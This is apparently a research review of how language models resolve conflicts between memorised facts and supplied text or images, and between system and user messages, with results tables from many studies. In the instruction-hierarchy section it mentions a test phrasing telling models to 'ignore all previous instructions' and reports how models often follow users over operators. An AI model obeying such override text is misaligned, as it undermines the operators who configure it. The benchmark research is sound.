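The Pythia models are the closest siblings in the study. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each model assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one. In prompts with filler, the filler came between the false statement and the question.

| Pythia model | No filler | 128 tokens of biology | 128 tokens on other capitals | Negated statement, no filler |
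|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 | 93 | 70 | 97 |
| 410M | 89 | 90 | 49 | 81 |
| 1B | 84 | 70 | 52 | 68 |
| 1.4B | 47 | 95 | 34 | 27 |
| 2.8B | 29 | 93 | 41 | 9 |
| 6.9B | 54 | 81 | 36 | 23 |
| 12B | 51 | 62 | 31 | 9 |

Without filler, the 2.8-billion-parameter model relied on memory most, and its two larger siblings relied on it less. Yu and colleagues tested models only up to this size, which made the trend look steadier than it is. Each size is represented by a single training run, so the peak could be due to chance.

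Filler text about plant cells, which had nothing to do with capitals, raised the 2.8B model's rate of in-context answers from 29% to 93% when placed after the false statement. This took the model from the lowest rate in the comparison to one of the highest. When the filler came before the false statement, the rate was only 40.7%. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that this result is hard to reconcile with simple copying of recent text, which should be strongest when the false statement comes right before the question. In the smallest models, context-following fell steadily as the filler grew longer.

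The last column covers prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is not London." The 160M model still preferred the false city 97% of the time, so its apparent trust in context is mostly a tendency to repeat a city it has just read. Negation lowered the 12B model's rate from 51% to 9%. Repeating the original false statement twice in the prompt raised the rate to between 85% and 97% for every model size.

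Since all seven models had the same training data, size, depth, learning rate and chance remain as possible causes of these differences.

The filler effect was inconsistent outside Pythia. The same biology text raised context-following by 22.8 percentage points in one Ministral 3 model and lowered it by 38.8 in another. But when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim, all 31 models followed the context more, by a median of 19 points.

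The wording of the question mattered even more. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the original question-and-answer format with four sentences for the model to complete, including "The capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in the question format and 95% of the time after "Of course". This 95-point swing was the largest among the 31 models. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which matches a separate experiment on Pythia alone. GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16 points.

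Wording can create or remove a difference between models. In the question format, Pythia-2.8B preferred the memorised capital 71% of the time, while Qwen3-14B never did. After "Of course", both mostly answered from memory.

### When the set-up looks like a difference between models

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether language models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. For *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer wherever it appeared. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. They tested T5, a Google language model, after fine-tuning it to answer questions from a passage. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a set of general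 questions, and up to 75% after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. It relied on memory most for questions it had seen during fine-tuning, and larger versions relied on memory more, across sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models usually accepted that answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that they did so about 96% of the time, while the models in the 2021 study ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. The proposed explanation is that swapping names makes a passage less coherent, since the rest of the text still fits the original answer and may make the new one look implausible.

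Fouilhé and colleagues varied the coherence of the context while keeping the model fixed, and their results support this explanation. The Qwen3-8B base model followed the single false sentence 39% of the time and the coherent passage 97% of the time. But the models in the two older studies also differed in their training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a model that had learned to answer from many passages at once. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 with a single passage per question, so some of its reliance on memory may have come from fine-tuning.

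Jeripity Venkata proposes that studies of memory and context fall into three "regimes", each with its own main influence on the answer:

- The model sees only a document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
- The model has already given its own answer when it sees a document that contradicts it. The model's certainty about the fact matters most.
- An instruction says which source to use. The instruction matters most.

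The experiments paired each of 450 factual questions from the PopQA dataset with a one-sentence false "document". The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document. The last two columns cover only 100 of these questions.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
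| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The effect of instructions is well supported. Changing the instruction moved every model by at least 29 points on the same questions and documents.

The evidence about prior commitment is weaker. To create a prior commitment, Jeripity Venkata placed the model's earlier answer in the conversation as its own turn, then added the words "New source disagrees" before the false sentence. In another version, the model was told what it had said earlier but didn't get that warning. Claude then followed the document 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. The drop in the table could come from the warning, the form of the conversation, or both.

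Certainty is also hard to separate from knowledge. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the document for 95.3% of obscure subjects but 71.7% of well-known ones, and three of the other four models had similar gaps. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and the main regressions did not control for this. A model that follows the document about an obscure film may have been guessing when it first answered. In the version without the warning, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

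The paper does not directly test the claim about document quality, because every document was a single confident sentence. Its discussion also misstates GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, which is the rate for obscure facts. The correct rate is 71.0%.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the regime matters more than the model. This is true when the model sees only a document or must use only the document, because most or all of the models then behave alike, but not in the other two columns, where the models range from 53.4% to 96.0% and from 6.1% to 70.8%. The framework is a good reason not to compare rates from different set-ups, but it does not explain why models differ within the same set-up.

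*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives independent evidence that the effect of a conflict depends on the task. The study first identified what each of six models believed about a question, then put the same conflict into five tasks. Conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it lowered accuracy when the model had to answer from the passage alone or to ignore the passage and answer from memory. On the memory task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd.

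GPT-5.2 often failed to ignore a plausible passage in Sun and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.5 almost always ignored a false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's. The newer model may be better at this, but the tests also differ. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, while Jeripity Venkata used single sentences and warned that the document might contain errors.

Conflicts between memory and context can also distort the scoring of such studies. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 free-text answers against an answer key. Its agreement with human judges (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. It sometimes marked an answer that matched the key as wrong because the answer was false in the real world. When a language model is the judge, a study's results may therefore reflect the judge's memory as well as the tested model's behaviour.

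### Images against memory

A picture can also contradict what a model has learned. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,049 such conflicts, including a picture of a horse with the wrong number of legs. They told six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families either to answer from the image alone or to ignore it. On count, weight, and place and time, the models tended to answer from what they had learned rather than from the image. On colour and size they tended to follow the image, sometimes even when told to ignore it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses similar questions about pictures such as a blue strawberry, but its quantitative analyses exclude every object whose pictured or usual colour the model got wrong.

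Failure to detect the unusual details does not fully explain the models' errors. Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the language model's final-layer values. The generator was trained only on photographs of real things, so it was unlikely to add a leg on its own. It still reproduced the unusual number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by sampling several answers to each question. With eight samples instead of one, the chance of at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points in three models. More samples can only raise that chance, but the size of the rise shows that the correct answer often had a substantial probability.

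In other tests, models usually followed an image rather than their memory. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across about 430 scenes shown with pictures, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the common-sense word only 27% of the time, and Gemma3 only 24%.

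Ortu and colleagues designed their data set so that the picture would override common sense, so these rates do not measure how often models follow images over memory in general. Their scenes also show the conflicting object directly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models followed memory most on questions that often required a further step, such as counting or using a balance scale to tell which object is heavier. The type of question may explain more of the disagreement than the choice of models.

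### Does trust in text carry over to images?

For each picture, Li and colleagues wrote a sentence making the same false claim. When told to use the evidence, models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7%, so a model's trust in supplied text is a poor predictor of its trust in a supplied image. When told to ignore the evidence, they succeeded almost equally often, 69.5% of the time with the sentence and 68.9% with the picture.

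The comparison favours text, because the sentence states the answer and the picture only shows it. Li and colleagues therefore treat the text results as an upper limit. They also scored how often a model could both follow the evidence when asked and ignore it when asked. In all three families, the gap between text and images on this score was wider in the larger model. In Qwen3.5, it was 18.0 points at 4 billion parameters and 55.8 at 9 billion.

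Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) avoided this imbalance in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. In their main test, the false statement was always text, and only the way the question identified its subject changed. For example, a model read that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then had to say where the tower is, given either its name or a photograph. They kept only subjects the model could recognise and facts it knew. The table gives the percentage of memorised answers for two kinds of question.

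| Model | Building's country, named | Building's country, pictured | Artist, work named | Artist, work pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.9 | 83.4 | 24.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
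| Ministral-3-14B | 91.1 | 98.3 | 37.4 | 84.7 |

Most models relied on memory more when the question used a picture. The two Gemma models behaved almost identically on named buildings but differed by 80 points on pictured ones, so a text-only test would have missed the difference. In the Qwen family, reliance on memory did not change steadily with size. The 32B model relied on memory far more than either the 7B or the 72B model on named buildings.

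Paraselli and colleagues attribute the effect of pictures to timing. In a transformer, the MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the positions where it appears in the input. When the question names the subject, attention to the false statement weakens this retrieval. When a picture shows the subject instead, the model needs more layers to recognise it, so retrieval has already happened by the time the model could connect the subject with the false statement.

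Two interventions support this account. Blocking attention from the subject to the false statement made models rely on memory much more for named subjects but changed little for pictured ones. Inserting the picture's late-layer values into the first layer gave the model a recognisable subject from the start, and memorised answers fell to nearly the rate for named subjects. These experiments used the smallest model from each family, so they do not by themselves explain why Gemma-3-27B does not show the effect.

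Asking models to reason in writing before answering did not reliably close the gap. Repeating the question's photograph beside the false statement "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo" did more to close it, as models then gave fewer memorised answers about pictured subjects. A different photograph of the same building had a weaker effect.

### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Some of these choices depend on a few attention heads. Yu and colleagues measured how much each head in Pythia-1.4B raised the score of the memorised capital relative to the false one in the context. One head, in layer 15, raised it strongly. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 increased the share of answers taken from the context to 88% and cut the share from memory to 4%, but getting the model to answer from memory more often was harder.

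*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found two kinds of attention head in the later layers of GPT-2 XL. Memory heads recall the stored answer, and context heads copy the one in the prompt. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average use of memory on the capitals test from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Ortu and colleagues found similar heads for image input in LLaVA-NeXT. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured common sense.

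These roles can change with how the false claim is presented. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and tested it on two versions of the capitals test, one that stated the false capital in a single sentence and one that supported it with a coherent paragraph. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false capital by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most increased context-following with the single sentence, two reduced it when removed in the paragraph version.

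The detailed figures cover one model and one kind of fact, but they make it risky to explain a difference between siblings by the strength of a "memory head" found with a single prompt. The same head may have the opposite effect when the model reads a longer document. The effects of several heads are also not additive. With the coherent paragraph, removing the best single head raised the probability of the true capital from 0.03 to 0.12, removing the best three raised it to 0.24, and removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

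## Released chat models compared: system message against user message

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested how reliably chat models follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message above the user message. They combined 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible rules about the reply's language, capitalization, word count, sentence count or use of certain keywords. They put each rule in a pair in the system message in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts, and every prompt also had a longer, more realistic version. The table compares how often the models obeyed a rule given on its own in the short prompts with how often they followed only the system message's rule across all the conflicts.

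| Model | Single rule obeyed (%) | System rule followed in conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 45.8 |

GPT-4o was better than GPT-4o mini at following a single rule, but it followed the system message slightly less often when the system and user messages conflicted. Some replies followed neither message, for example by mixing two languages.

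The models also favoured some rules regardless of which message contained them. When Geng and colleagues put both conflicting rules in the user message, all six models favoured lowercase over capitals, ten or more sentences over fewer than five, and leaving the keywords out over using them. Qwen strongly favoured answers of under 50 words, and Llama-3.1-8B answers of over 300. If the system message had always contained the rule for long answers, Llama would have seemed to favour the system message and Qwen the user message, even if the rule's placement had no effect on either model.

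### The same-channel control

Balp-Straffon and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate these habits from the effect of the system message. Their 41 pairs of incompatible rules cover format, language, word choice, tone, grammar and content. For example, a reply must use bullets or numbers, the past or the present tense, or "Hello" or "Greetings" as its first word. Programs check which rule a reply followed, and the researchers revised 19 of the 41 checkers after auditing them against actual replies. They ran every pair in four conditions:

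- One rule is in the system message, and the user message contains only the task.
- One rule is in the user message, and there is no system message.
- The system message has one rule and the user message has the opposite one.
- Both rules are in the user message. This is the same-channel control.

With 50 tasks, both assignments of the rules, and five phrasings for each side in the third condition, each model received 114,800 prompts. One of the user phrasings tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, which pulls down the overall compliance rates. The study's main measure avoids this problem by using only the plain phrasing:

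System Authority Delta = rate of following the system message's rule − rate of following the same rule when it comes first in a single user message

A hypothetical model faces the conflict between JSON and plain English 100 times in each arrangement. It writes JSON 90 times when the system message asks for JSON, and plain English 30 times when the system message asks for plain English, so it follows the system message in 120 of 200 conflicts, a rate of 0.60. With both rules in the user message, it follows the first one 95 times when that is JSON and 45 times when it is plain English, a rate of 0.70. The delta is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. Moving the first rule into the system message makes the model less likely to follow it, even though the 0.60 rate alone looks like mild respect for the developer.

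The table gives the delta for all eight models and the share of replies to conflicts that commented on the contradiction.

| Model | System Authority Delta | Replies that commented on the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3 |
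| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the top three models hierarchy-respecting and the bottom three anti-hierarchy, and find no channel effect in the middle two. Wording affected the groups differently. A system message that claimed absolute priority over the user raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 0.27 over a plain one, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Size and chat templates in the Gemma family

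Within Gemma 4, the delta rises with size, from −0.03 in E2B to +0.19 in E4B and +0.45 in the 31-billion-parameter model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Google may have trained the sizes differently. The deltas of the two Llama models differ by only 0.03 even though one model is about nine times the size of the other, but these models also come from different releases.

Gemma-3-27B's near-zero delta has a simpler explanation. Its chat template has no system role, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put system-level instructions in the user's prompt. The conflict condition is therefore almost identical to the same-channel control, so a delta near zero is expected and is little evidence of how Google trained the model to treat developers. The missing system role may also explain why the model so often pointed out the contradiction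 without settling it in the developer's favour.

Gemma 4 has a separate marker for system turns, according to the Chinese edition of Google's prompt guide, *Gemma 4 提示格式*. Gemma-4-E2B still had a delta near zero, so a separate marker is not enough to give the system message authority.

### Position, role and label

Unlike a user message, a system message comes first, has its own role in the chat template, and often contains text that identifies it as a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied the position and role while keeping the text fixed. Their 1,080 scenarios, which Claude Opus 5 agents wrote and the researchers reviewed, concern ordinary software work, such as which tool to call or how to format field names. They collected about 1.9 million replies from 14 open models in the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. The Qwen models ran both with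 and without written reasoning, making 26 configurations in total. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

The order of the instructions had a large effect, but its direction depended on whether they shared a message. Across configurations, the first of two conflicting instructions won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 76% to 53%.

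This matters for the System Authority Delta because the control puts both rules in one message and the conflict puts them in two. A model that favours the first line within a message, but not across messages, will have a delta that is too low. The positive deltas are therefore reliably positive and may be understated. The negative ones are less certain. Llama-3.1-8B may not give an instruction less weight for being in the system message, and may just follow the most recent message. Laddha and colleagues did not test Llama or Qwen2.5, so the size of this effect in the three "anti-hierarchy" models is unknown. Either way, those models do not give the system message the authority that developers intend.

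The families differed more clearly when an operator's instruction, placed first in the system message, conflicted with a later instruction from another source. Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction 6% to 17% of the time and mostly followed the later one instead. Qwen 3.5 models followed the operator's instruction 12% to 42% of the time, and the two gpt-oss models did so 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages, and *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) also found that such training improves compliance. However, gpt-oss often took no action, and these percentages exclude those replies. With them included, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b only 35%.

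To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues sent the same labelled text ("Operator policy for this deployment", followed by the instruction) in either the real system message or a user message. The two gpt-oss models give the clearest evidence that the role matters. When the operator's text came last, it won about 88% of the time in the developer message, which gpt-oss uses for such instructions, but in a user message it won only 54% of the time in one model and 63% in the other. The position and wording were the same, so the role accounts for these differences of about 33 and 25 points.

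The system role did not always help. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction placed first won less often in the system message than in a user message. This drop appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The tool descriptions are a plausible cause, since no configuration showed the drop in formatting tasks, which had no such tools. The chat templates write these descriptions into the system or developer turn, so an instruction in the system message sat beside a block of technical text, while one in a user message came after it.

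The experiment does not measure the effect of the label itself, because the label stayed the same when the role changed.

### Social cues

Other studies vary how a text describes its source. In the 2026 version of *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues report that cues of authority, expertise and consensus influenced models more than the system and user roles did. They suggest that models learn these social patterns in pretraining, and that the patterns can outweigh what post-training adds. This is plausible because ordinary text often shows people deferring to experts and majorities, while chat roles appear mostly in later training. But the study compared finished models and did not vary their pretraining.

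In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) looked for the difference inside Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts built from the same kinds of rules. Some prompts put one rule in the system message and a conflicting rule in the user message. The rest put both rules in the user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of professionals.

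Zeng estimated how much each rule's words contributed, through the attention heads, to the score of the reply's first token. The rule that should have won contributed at least as much as the other rule in 71.0% of conflicts between a majority and a minority, but in only 6.5% of conflicts between system and user. The two rules pushed the first token in opposite directions more often in the system–user conflicts (25.6% against 16.4%), which Zeng interprets as stronger detection of the conflict. These figures are only a rough guide to obedience, because the first token shows whether a reply is in English or French but gives little indication of whether it will stay under a word limit.

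Linear probes gave further evidence that the two kinds of authority are separate in this model. The direction that best predicted whether the model would follow the system message or the user message was distinct from the directions for the three social cues, which resembled one another. How much a model defers to a "CEO" may therefore be a poor predictor of how much it defers to a system message.

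Zeng also tried to make the model follow the system message by changing its internal values. The change added the difference between their averages on the majority–minority prompts and on the system–user prompts. In the test, one message asked for fewer than five words about the capital of China and the other asked for more than 30. The replies became shorter whichever message asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the intervention strengthens instruction-following regardless of role, but a general shift towards short answers would produce the same result.

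### Inside a model that sides with the user

Across all phrasings, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in 10% of the conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested, close to the 10.1% in *Control Illusion*. They also trained linear probes on the model's internal values at the last position before the reply to predict which message it would follow. They used equal numbers of replies that followed the system message and the user message, so guessing would be right half the time. The best probe had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97.

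Much of this accuracy was possible without the model's internal values. A classifier given only the two conflicting rules, the wording of each instruction and which rule was in the system message scored 0.80, because some rules nearly always win. Adding the internal values raised accuracy by 17 points. The best probes for two other models were similarly accurate, but they used internal values from the reply itself. The Qwen2.5-7B probe used the end of the reply and scored 0.95, against 0.75 without internal values. The gpt-oss-20b probe used the start of the reply and scored 0.93, against 0.77. The Qwen2.5-7B score may therefore partly reflect what the model had already written.

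In Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome is largely predictable before the model writes its first word. This does not show that the model represents the system message as having more authority, because any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases. There may also be no single signal for following the system message. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of rule had an average accuracy of 0.68 within that category but 0.50 on other categories, no better than guessing. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56.

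The researchers then used directions from such probes to change Llama's replies. They trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts (JSON or plain English, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings"). They added the average of the four directions to Llama's values in layer 12 while it was writing. System compliance rose from 0.132 to 0.530, not counting replies that broke down into repetition or other unusable text. The direction that separated the two outcomes most accurately raised compliance to only 0.156, so a direction that predicts a choice well may do little to change it.

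Compliance exceeded 0.65 in six of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment, but it stayed near zero when the system message asked for JSON or for the past tense. The 0.530 may be too high because the tense checker treated a lack of past-tense verbs as evidence of the present tense, and so gave credit for replies in the future tense. One such reply answered a request for ways to save money with a list of things the user would never be able to do.

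Even so, the intervention changed many replies without retraining. Llama-3.1-8B's weights can produce replies that follow the system message, though the model rarely gives them by default, and it already obeyed the same rules when nothing conflicted with them. Its low compliance therefore comes largely from how it resolves the conflict. This suggests that a fairly small change in training could give a sibling the opposite trust ordering, but the evidence comes from one model and the same four conflicts used to derive the steering direction.

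### Newer models and other kinds of rules

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reports much higher compliance. The benchmark includes 499 conflicts between system and user messages, each run five times on each of 32 model configurations. The rules cover format, permitted topics, accuracy, data disclosure and tool use. Models followed the system message 84.6% of the time on average, ranging from 56.4% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 98.5% for GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort.

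Newer models explain only part of the difference, because GPT-4o scored 85.7% in McCauley and colleagues' tests and 40.8% in *Control Illusion*. McCauley and colleagues often have the system message forbid something that the user then requests, such as saying a particular word, and a refusal can count as success. *Control Illusion* used two equally direct rules and required the reply to follow the one in the system message. McCauley and colleagues also did not swap the rules between the two messages or put both in the user message, so their scores reflect both the system message's authority and how easy each rule is to follow.

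Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule, averaging 93.8% for limits on topics and opinions but only 53.2% for a ban on using any tools. On a matched set of direct requests, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. For Qwen 3 235B, it rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

Some configurations differ mainly in how much they reason before answering. The table gives their compliance in the system–user conflicts.

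| Model | Less or no reasoning (%) | More reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 84.4 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.5 | 90.8 |

Each Gemma row compares the same weights with reasoning off and on, so the differences cannot come from architecture, training data or fine-tuning. But reasoning does not always favour the system message. Laddha and colleagues found that it made an operator's instruction succeed more often in four of five Qwen 3 models but less often in five of seven Qwen 3.5 models. A comparison of two siblings therefore needs to use the same reasoning setting for both.

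The distance between the two messages can matter even more. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, inserted unrelated conversation between a system message that required English and a user request for French. Gemma-4-31B, which had the highest System Authority Delta in the single-turn tests, complied with the system message 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. It could still detect the conflict almost perfectly when prompted to look for one.

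In a test with a wider range of formatting rules, Kariyappa and Suh used the models' written reasoning to find where failures began. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed with no inserted exchanges, its reasoning mostly identified both instructions but gave priority to the wrong one. As the conversation grew longer, its reasoning more often left out or misstated the system instruction. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but this pattern suggests that a model can follow the user either because it ranks the user higher or because it has lost track of the system message.

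## Weakening one source at a time: strong evidence or heavy weighting

A model may usually follow captions over photographs because it gets stronger evidence from the captions or because it gives them a larger integration weight. A win rate can't distinguish between these two causes.

Psychologists faced the same problem with the human senses. They concluded from early experiments that one sense dominates another, but when they blurred people's vision in later experiments, they found that the dominant sense could change. Researchers now test language models in much the same way, by damaging one source in small steps and measuring how much the answer changes.

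### A grid of damaged texts and images

Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicts between a text and an image. Of these, 1,000 use documents from DocVQA and 1,000 use photographs from VQAv2, with the false texts from Deng and colleagues' benchmark. The other 765 use real-world scenes from RealworldQA, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote their false texts. In one conflict, a scanned invoice shows the number 100001 but the text gives 52479. The main tests used four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

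The researchers blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels. Before blurring, they resized all the images to a similar pixel count, because the document scans had about 15 times as many pixels as the photographs. They also replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the words in each text with random words from the same data set. A word replaced at one level stayed replaced at every higher level, so each step only removed information. Combining the six levels of blur with the six levels of word replacement gave 36 versions of every conflict.

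All four models shifted gradually towards whichever source was less damaged, but the speed depended on the material. On documents, the mildest blur moved Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image to the text. The change was slower on photographs and scenes, probably because a light blur destroys small print but leaves the colour of a traffic light visible.

### From Bayes' rule to two weights

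To find out what drives these shifts, Barua and colleagues derived how an observer following Bayes' rule would combine the sources. Call the text's answer A and the image's answer B. After the observer has seen both sources, the odds between the answers are:

P(A | text, image) / P(B | text, image) = [ P(text, image | A) / P(text, image | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ]

The last factor is the prior, which is how strongly the observer favours A over B from the question alone. The factor before it compares how probable this text and image would be if A were true and if B were true. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

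joint log-odds = evidence from text and image together + prior

The next step assumes that the text and the image are independent once the true answer is known. P(text, image | A) then equals P(text | A) × P(image | A), and likewise for B, so the evidence splits in two:

joint log-odds = text evidence + image evidence + prior

This assumption would fail if, for example, a clear photograph made the model doubt the text itself.

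So far, each source counts exactly as much in combination as it does alone. A real model may systematically overuse or underuse one of them, so Barua and colleagues also assume that each source has its own weight, which stays the same across all the conflicts in a data set:

joint log-odds = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

Image evidence is normally negative, because it favours B.

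The researchers measure the model's log-odds with four prompts: the question alone, the question with the text, the question with the image, and the question with both. The log-odds from the question alone are the prior. The text and image prompts also contain the question, so their log-odds include the prior. Subtracting it from each gives the text evidence and the image evidence. The researchers then choose the two weights that best predict the log-odds from the prompt with both sources.

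Suppose a text says the sky is gray and a photograph shows it as blue. Given only the question, a model's log-odds for gray over blue are −1. Adding only the text raises them to 3, and adding only the photograph lowers them to −4. The text evidence is therefore 3 − (−1) = 4, and the image evidence is −4 − (−1) = −3. With both weights at 1, the joint log-odds are 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so gray and blue are equally likely.

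The fitted weights for photographs break this tie in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a text weight of 0.855 and an image weight of 0.590, which gives 3.42 − 1.77 − 1 = 0.65, or a 66% probability of gray. Qwen3.5-4B has weights of 0.426 and 0.756, which gives 1.70 − 2.27 − 1 = −1.56, or 17%. So two siblings could read both sources equally well and still give different answers.

### Two Qwen models on the same conflicts

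In practice, the siblings' evidence differs too. The table compares the two Qwen models on undamaged inputs. The evidence ratio is the average text evidence divided by the size of the average image evidence, and the weight ratio is the text weight divided by the image weight. If we ignore the prior, the text outweighs the image on average when the product of the two ratios is above 1.

| Model | Data set | Evidence ratio | Weight ratio | Product |
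|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DocVQA | 1.36 | 1.063 | 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VQAv2 | 1.40 | 1.449 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RealworldQA | 2.66 | 1.436 | 3.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | DocVQA | 1.44 | 0.661 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | VQAv2 | 2.03 | 0.563 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RealworldQA | 2.88 | 0.675 | 1.94 |

On documents, the text wins for Qwen2.5-VL and the image wins narrowly for Qwen3.5. This difference comes from weighting, since the evidence ratios are nearly equal and Qwen3.5's favours the text slightly more. If the two models swapped weight ratios, both outcomes would reverse. Qwen3.5's product would be 1.53, so the text would win, and Qwen2.5-VL's would be 0.90, so the image would win.

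Qwen3.5's weighted evidence favours the image, but by too little to outweigh the prior. The weighted text evidence averages about 2.36 and the image evidence about −2.48, a lead of 0.12 for the image. The prior on these questions favours the text's answer by an average of 0.17, which brings the total to about zero.

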